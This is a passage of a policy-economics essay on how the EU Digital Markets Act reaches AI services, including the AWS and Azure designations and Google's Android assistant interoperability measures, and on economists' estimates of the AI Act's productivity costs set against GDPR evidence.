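The DMA has no category for AI models, but it can still apply to AI. When AI is a feature of a designated service, as with the AI-written answers in Google Search, that service's duties already cover it. An AI product may also fit an existing category, such as virtual assistants or search engines, and its owner can then become a gatekeeper. Legislators could also amend the law to add generative AI as a new category.

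*Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act?* (Kirkwood, 2025) describes a dispute among lawyers over making AI a new category of core platform service. Ayşe Gizem Yaşar of the London School of Economics and her co-authors support the new category, arguing that the law cannot otherwise reach an AI company with no other core platform service, such as OpenAI. They also note that the rule against forcing a gatekeeper's customers to sign up for a second service applies only if that second service is on the DMA's list. Alba Ribera Martínez, a competition lawyer, replies that most of the DMA's duties suit standalone AI poorly. For example, the limits on combining personal data would take effect only after a developer had trained its model. She also expects companies to withhold features from Europe.

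If chatbots that carry out tasks for their users count as virtual assistants, OpenAI could become a gatekeeper under the existing DMA, which weakens the case for a new category. None of these options would cover Nvidia's chip business, because chips, the most concentrated layer, are not a core platform service under the DMA.

In its first review of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), on 28 April 2026, the European Commission chose not to propose any amendments. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* that many of those consulted wanted the law to cover more of AI and cloud computing. According to the Commission's *DMA Review*, officials will apply the existing duties to AI features and consider whether some AI services count as virtual assistants. The law firm Perkins Coie notes in *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets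 Act* that the Commission may adjust gatekeepers' duties for cloud computing through a delegated act, which does not require a new law.

The Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2025. On 25 June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that both should be designated gatekeepers even though they fall short of the numerical thresholds, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Stan's *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the final decision would come in November 2026. But Pritchard's *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (2026) reports that the designations were still unconfirmed on 6 December, although two unnamed sources had told Reuters to expect them.

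The cloud cases also weaken Korinek and Vipra's criticism that the DMA may not keep up with AI because a company must meet its criteria for three years. That condition is part of the numerical test, and the Commission can designate a company without it after an investigation. But an investigation also takes time, and the cloud cases have already lasted more than a year.

### Search data and rival assistants on Android

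On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted two binding decisions on how Google must comply with the DMA. One requires Google to share anonymised search data with competitors from January 2027, at a price set by a formula. Chatbots that offer search can also get the data, according to *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The requirement resembles the data sharing that Korinek and Vipra proposed, and it uses anonymisation to address the conflict with privacy law. It should help competitors improve their search results, but it gives them no access to Google's other data.

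The other decision applies Article 6(7), which requires gatekeepers to let rivals use the same operating system features that the gatekeepers' own services use. On Android phones, Google's Gemini can respond to a spoken command, read the screen and act inside other apps, but competing assistants have only limited access to these functions. About 60% of smartphone users in the EU have an Android device.

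The Commission published draft measures in April 2026 and finalised them in July with significant changes. The final version keeps 12 of the draft's 13 features, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis. Five of them are now available only to assistants certified by Google or by a body that Google approves. These five include access to data stored by other apps and operating those apps, which an assistant needs to do for many of its most useful tasks. Google can suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause serious harm.

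Some screening is reasonable, because an assistant that can read messages and make purchases could do a lot of damage. But Google will judge its own competitors, using criteria as vague as "advanced reasoning capabilities". In an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission insisted that a gatekeeper could not choose which companies benefit from Article 6(7). An independent certifier would have addressed the security risk without giving Google this power.

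The final measures also take effect later than the draft proposed. Most deadlines moved from early 2027 to summer 2027, and rivals must wait until August 2028 for the feature that lets an assistant listen continuously for its spoken command. Google will have to publish fewer routine progress reports, so competitors will find it harder to spot delays.

*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, appeared two weeks before the final decision. It predicted that the measures would prevent a monopoly in AI services and encourage investment in European AI companies, provided the Commission adopted and enforced them as drafted. Because of the certification process, that condition is no longer fully met. The paper also identified a gap on Apple's phones, where Apple's partnership with Google over Gemini may need a separate investigation.

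## What regulation costs Europe: forecasts and evidence, 2024 to 2026

In December 2023, as EU negotiators were settling the AI Act, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that Europe might end up regulating technology it no longer produced. Economists have since tried to estimate what the Act and related laws cost. Because many of the Act's heaviest duties have not yet taken effect, economists have relied on forecasts and on the effects of older laws.

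### What economists expected in 2024

Around the end of March 2024, shortly after the European Parliament approved the Act, the Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business polled its panel of 49 economists on Europe. The center is not part of CEPR, but CEPR's founder, Richard Portes, sits on the panel.

The panel judged one statement that the Act would probably leave Europe's technology companies at a "substantial disadvantage" to rivals elsewhere, and another that a clear set of rules would probably "enhance research and innovation by firms building the new technology".

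According to ANSA's *Experts uncertain about impact of AI Act on EU tech firms* (2024), 31% of the panel were uncertain whether the act would put EU tech firms at a substantial disadvantage, 16% disagreed, 2% strongly agreed and 35% did not answer. The remaining 16% or so presumably agreed. On innovation, 24% agreed, 8% disagreed and 22% were uncertain. Clark Center's *AI + EU = ?* weights each answer by the economist's confidence, which puts the uncertain share on the disadvantage question at 49% of those who responded. The center calls an effect "substantial" only if it is large enough to affect behaviour, so an economist who expected modest compliance costs could reasonably disagree that the disadvantage would be substantial.

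The comments published by the Clark Center help explain the split. Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute thought the complexity of compliance might drive some entrepreneurs out of the EU. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics expected higher costs but also incentives for open-source models, which could help Europe catch up. He judged the balance "probably negative". Patrick Honohan of Trinity College Dublin doubted that the Act would be what held European companies back.

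Jan Pieter Krahnen of Goethe University pointed out that the Act binds every developer active in Europe, wherever it is based. The burden may still be unequal, because a start-up that sells mainly in Europe must recover the cost of compliance from its European customers, while an American rival can spread it over worldwide sales.

The panel was far more confident about the effects of EU regulation in general. In an autumn 2024 poll described in the Clark Center's *Europe's Lagging Tech Sector*, 73% agreed that EU bureaucracy and regulations substantially constrain innovation, and 9% disagreed. Almost half also blamed the conduct of the dominant US technology companies.

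### The IMF's estimate

The most detailed forecast is in *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025), a paper by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It adapts a method that the economist Daron Acemoglu had applied to the United States. The method multiplies three numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do, the fraction of those tasks for which using AI is profitable, and the saving in total cost when a company uses it. Acemoglu's figures were 19.9%, 23% and about 15%, which imply a gain of about 0.7% in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined).

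Misch and colleagues lower the middle number to 18% for Europe, because lower wages give companies less reason to save labour. In their data, each extra euro of hourly pay is associated with about half a percentage point more AI use, and they put US wages about €9.60 an hour higher than Europe's. They raise the first number by using a more optimistic measure of what AI can do. With these inputs, they estimate a gain of about 1.1% over five years across 31 countries (the EU, Britain, Iceland, Norway and Switzerland). Other plausible inputs change the estimates greatly. Norway's gain ranges from almost nothing to about 5.1% across their 44 scenarios.

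They then assume that regulation halves AI's usefulness in the activities it affects.

| Type of regulation | Activities the IMF economists treat as affected | Cut in the gain | Percentage points over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| National occupational rules | Jobs that require a licence or set training | About 15% | 0.17 |
| AI Act | Hard tasks, such as diagnosis, and occupations that include high-risk tasks | About 15% | 0.17 |
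| Privacy law | Information and communication, finance, health and social work | 10% | 0.11 |
| All three together | | Well over 30% | More than 0.33 |

The widely quoted loss of "over 30%" is therefore about a third of a percentage point, and the AI Act accounts for less than half of it. On these figures the Act would cost Europe about €1.65 for every €1,000 of output by the end of the five years.

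Misch and colleagues assumed the halving as a middle course between no effect and a complete halt to AI use. Their method multiplies its inputs, so the estimated loss changes in proportion to the assumed reduction. If halving AI's usefulness in the activities affected by the Act removes 15% of the gain, those activities must supply about 30% of it. A reduction of a tenth would then lower the gain by 0.03 percentage points, and a complete halt would lower it by 0.33.

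The estimate probably applies the Act too broadly. Developers of large models bear the Act's duties for those models and can comply once for all their customers, so it is unclear why these duties would deter a hospital from using one. The Act also classifies particular uses as high-risk, not whole occupations. A recruiter who drafts a job advertisement with a chatbot has no high-risk duties, but the IMF's method lowers estimated AI use throughout the recruiter's occupation. Since the paper appeared in April 2025, legislators have postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027, about halfway through the five years the estimate covers.

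Another input may make the estimate too low. The share of tasks for which AI is profitable comes from a study of computer vision systems that cost a typical company $2 million to $3 million, but many companies now rent general-purpose AI cheaply. Misch and colleagues acknowledge that the gains could be about three and a half times as large if costs were much lower. Europe's gain would then be nearly 4%, and a 15% cut would reduce it by almost 0.6 percentage points.

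### Why Europeans use less AI at work

European workers are less likely than US workers to use generative AI in their jobs, as we would expect if regulation were already holding Europe back. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in mid-2025 and again in early 2026 for *Mind the Gap* (CEPR discussion paper 21337). In the second survey, 43% of US workers used generative AI in their jobs, compared with 32% of European workers. The European rates ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain.

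Bick and colleagues first work out how much of the gap in AI use comes from differences in age, sex, education, occupation, industry and firm size. Suppose that 40% of American workers and 30% of Europeans had degrees, and that American graduates were 25 percentage points more likely than other Americans to use AI. Education would then explain 2.5 points of the gap. Together, these characteristics explain 6.1 of the 10.9 points between the US and the European average, or about 55%.

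Most of the rest disappears after adjusting for whether employers encourage staff to use AI. In five of the six countries, encouragement and workforce composition together account for more than 95% of the gap, according to *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026), a St. Louis Fed summary by the same economists. Encouragement is more common in firms that reward performance, promote on merit and deal with poor work.

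Brookings' *Mind the gap*, a summary of the research, concludes that management practices caused most of the gap. That is too strong, because the surveys show only that encouragement and use are correlated. Firms may promote AI because their staff already like it. Bick and colleagues also do not test regulation, which could affect AI use through the factors they measure. An employer worried about data protection law may say little about AI, and strict rules may be one reason Europe has fewer large technology firms.

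Differences within Europe are more informative. Over 35% of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden used some form of AI in 2025, compared with under 10% in Greece, Poland and Romania, although the same AI Act and data protection law apply in all six countries. Bick and colleagues project 34% for US firms on the same definition, about the same as in the Netherlands. EU law may still lower AI use in every member state, but it evidently does not stop a member state from matching the US rate. Britain is outside the Act, yet its workers still trail Americans in AI use by about seven percentage points, and differences in workforce composition explain none of that gap.

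The gap may already affect output. From workers' own estimates of the time AI saves them, Bick and colleagues calculate that AI has raised labour productivity by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more in the US than in the European countries surveyed. That is at least three times the IMF's figure for the AI Act. Self-reported time savings are only a rough guide, however, because people may not spend the saved time on more work.

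### What firms gain from adopting AI

The cost of discouraging AI also depends on how much firms gain from using it. *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment* (CEPR discussion paper 21082), by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, combines a European Investment Bank survey with the accounts of more than 12,000 companies in the EU and the United States. It estimates that adopting AI raises a European firm's labour productivity by 4%, without reducing employment in the short run.

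The economists match each European firm with similar US firms and use the US firms' adoption rate to predict the European firm's. They do this because productive firms may adopt AI first, so a simple comparison of users and non-users would mislead. A European firm's own strengths, such as an unusually good manager, don't affect how many similar US firms use AI. The method fails if something else raises both AI use in the US firms and productivity in their European counterparts, such as a worldwide boom in demand for their products.

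AI's productivity gains are larger in medium and large firms and those that also invest in training and intangible assets. Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, which summarises the economists' February 2026 VoxEU column, reports that 45% of large firms had deployed AI but only 24% of small ones.

The 4% figure measures output per worker only at firms that adopt AI, so it is not comparable with the IMF's 1.1%. *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, the version of the study published by the Bank for International Settlements, attributes the gain to capital deepening, meaning more equipment and software per worker. If capital accounts for a third of output, 12% more capital per worker raises output per worker by about 4% even if total factor productivity does not change.

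Still, the figure allows a rough estimate of what regulation might cost. If rules deterred firms that produce 5% of Europe's output from adopting AI, output per worker would be about 0.2% lower. Nobody has yet measured how many firms the rules deter.

Other evidence on productivity is mixed. Bick and colleagues find that European industries in which AI use was 10 percentage points higher had 2 to 5 points more cumulative productivity growth in the years to 2024. If AI explained the whole difference, each adopting firm would be 20% to 50% more productive, many times the 4% estimate. Adopters tend to be large, which explains part of the gap between the estimates, but fast-growing industries probably also took up AI sooner. Bick and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the growth. The French university ENS (2026) reports a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany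 and Australia, in which more than 80% had seen no change in sales per employee over three years. Executives could easily miss a 4% gain amid normal fluctuations in sales.

### Evidence from the GDPR

Since economists cannot yet observe the AI Act's full effects, many look to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally* contains the best-known estimate of the GDPR's effect on companies. Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente, both then at Oxford, based the column on their 2022 working paper with Chen. In data from 61 countries, companies that sold to the EU lost 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales. Small technology firms lost about twice as much profit as the average, while the largest technology companies had no significant loss.

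The published estimates are smaller than the earlier ones. *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente 2024), the version published in *Economic Inquiry*, covers about 277,000 patent-holding firms in 31 countries and leaves EU companies out of the main analysis. It finds no significant effect on the average firm's profits or sales. Among technology firms, greater exposure to EU consumers is associated with 2.1% lower profits but no loss of sales, and the difference in profits is no longer significant by 2019.

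Anyone who cites the 8% figure should therefore also mention the later figure. Frey and Presidente do not call the published result causal, because something else may have affected the firms that sell most to Europe. The finding on small firms is also weaker. Small firms do worse when the economists measure size by staff or assets, but not when they measure it by sales.

Like the GDPR, the AI Act imposes fixed costs, such as new systems and specialist staff, which weigh more heavily on small firms. Frey and Presidente find that exceptional expenses rose sharply after the GDPR while ordinary operating costs did not, which suggests that much of the cost was one-off. Compliance spending on high-risk AI systems could also be largely one-off, though a company must repeat some of the work whenever it substantially changes a product.

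The comparison is poor in other ways. The GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data, whereas the AI Act's heavier duties apply to a limited set of uses. Frey and Presidente measure exposure by sales to consumers and exclude sales to businesses. High-risk AI systems go mostly to employers, banks, schools and public authorities, so the same method would miss much of the market the Act regulates. France's data protection authority, CNIL (2025), warns that many GDPR studies concern online advertising, which depends unusually heavily on personal data, and that applying their results to the whole economy overstates the cost. CNIL enforces the GDPR and so has an interest in the answer, but its argument is sound.

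The GDPR may matter more for what it directly adds to the cost of AI than as a model for the AI Act. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer and colleagues estimate that it raised the average cost of data by 20%. The economics newsletter Silicon Continent reports that two years after the GDPR took effect, EU firms stored 26% less data on average than US firms and had cut their computation by 15% relative to US firms. For companies that train or adapt models on customer records, these effects could outlast the initial compliance costs, and they would not go away if the AI Act were repealed.

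### Whether regulation explains Europe's lag

Many companies and economists believe that regulation is a large part of Europe's problem. In a German survey cited by Misch and colleagues, firms named regulation the most important barrier to using AI. Firms know their own costs, but managers are also more likely to blame EU rules than poor management.

Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* attributes the volume of EU rules to political incentives. The European Commission has little money to spend, so its officials make their careers by proposing laws, and governments and members of parliament have their own reasons to pass them. This may explain why the EU regulates so much, but it doesn't show how much any one law costs.

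The timing suggests that AI rules are not the main cause of Europe's slower productivity growth. Bick and colleagues report that output per hour rose by 85% in the United States and 29% in Europe between 1995 and 2025. Much of that gap had opened before the GDPR took effect in 2018, and the AI Act became law only in 2024. The FII Institute notes that Bruegel also argues against blaming digital regulation and points to a decline in European research and development over several decades. The Clark Center's panellists mentioned a lack of venture capital and different attitudes to entrepreneurship. Europe also has a shortage of computing capacity.

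Research on an earlier technology supports the emphasis on management. A 2012 study by Bloom and colleagues, which Bick and colleagues cite, found that American firms got more out of computers and software than European firms in the 1990s and 2000s, largely because they were better managed. The same was true of American-owned establishments in Europe, which had to follow European rules. General regulation could still matter, for instance by protecting badly managed firms from competition or discouraging small firms from growing. This is consistent with the Clark Center polls, in which economists were sure that EU rules as a whole hurt innovation but unsure about the AI Act.

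Economists writing about the Act in 2024 were similarly cautious. Meyers (2024), in *Is the EU's AI Act Merely a Distraction from Europe's Productivity Problem?*, thought the Act risked dampening investment but that parts of its design should limit the damage. Bertschek and Wambach (2024), in *AI in Europe*, expected the Act's effects to be ambiguous.

### What the cost estimates leave out

Misch and colleagues say their study is not a full cost-benefit analysis, and Frey and Presidente say the same of their work on privacy. Both studies measure losses to companies but not gains to other people. On the IMF's figures, the AI Act's benefits would exceed its cost if it prevented harm worth more than €1.65 for every €1,000 of output. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that harm, and much of it would never appear in productivity statistics. For example, if biased software rejects a qualified applicant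 and the employer hires someone equally good, output is unchanged, but the applicant misses out on the job.

Rules could also increase the use of AI by making people trust it. Under the IMF's method, if companies used AI for about 21% of suitable tasks instead of 18%, that would cancel out the Act's 15% cut. There is no good evidence that the Act has produced this modest increase or will produce it.

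The case for legal certainty is easier to follow. Jan Eeckhout of Pompeu Fabra University told the Clark Center that delayed or haphazard regulation would be worse for technology companies than the Act itself. Christian Leuz of Chicago Booth agreed that clear rules encourage investment, though only in systems that the rules allow. Honohan replied in effect that the rules were not yet clear. The EU later changed the timetable for the high-risk rules only days before they were due to start, which supports Honohan's view.

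### What economists can measure before the high-risk rules start

Some parts of the Act have been in force long enough to study. Researchers could compare how long developers take to release new models in the EU and elsewhere, before and after the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. They could also ask companies what they have spent on documentation and legal advice. Neither would measure the cost of the high-risk rules, but both would replace assumptions, such as the IMF's 50%, with data.

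Studies of the high-risk rules will need data from well before December 2027. In Frey and Presidente's data, technology firms' profits were already falling in 2017, a year before the GDPR became enforceable, because companies prepared early. Some providers of high-risk AI presumably also prepared early for the original deadline of August 2026, so part of the cost may already be in their accounts.

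The exemption for products already on sale could make launches of high-risk systems jump in late 2027 and drop in early 2028. Comparing only those two periods could make a change in timing look like a lasting loss of innovation.
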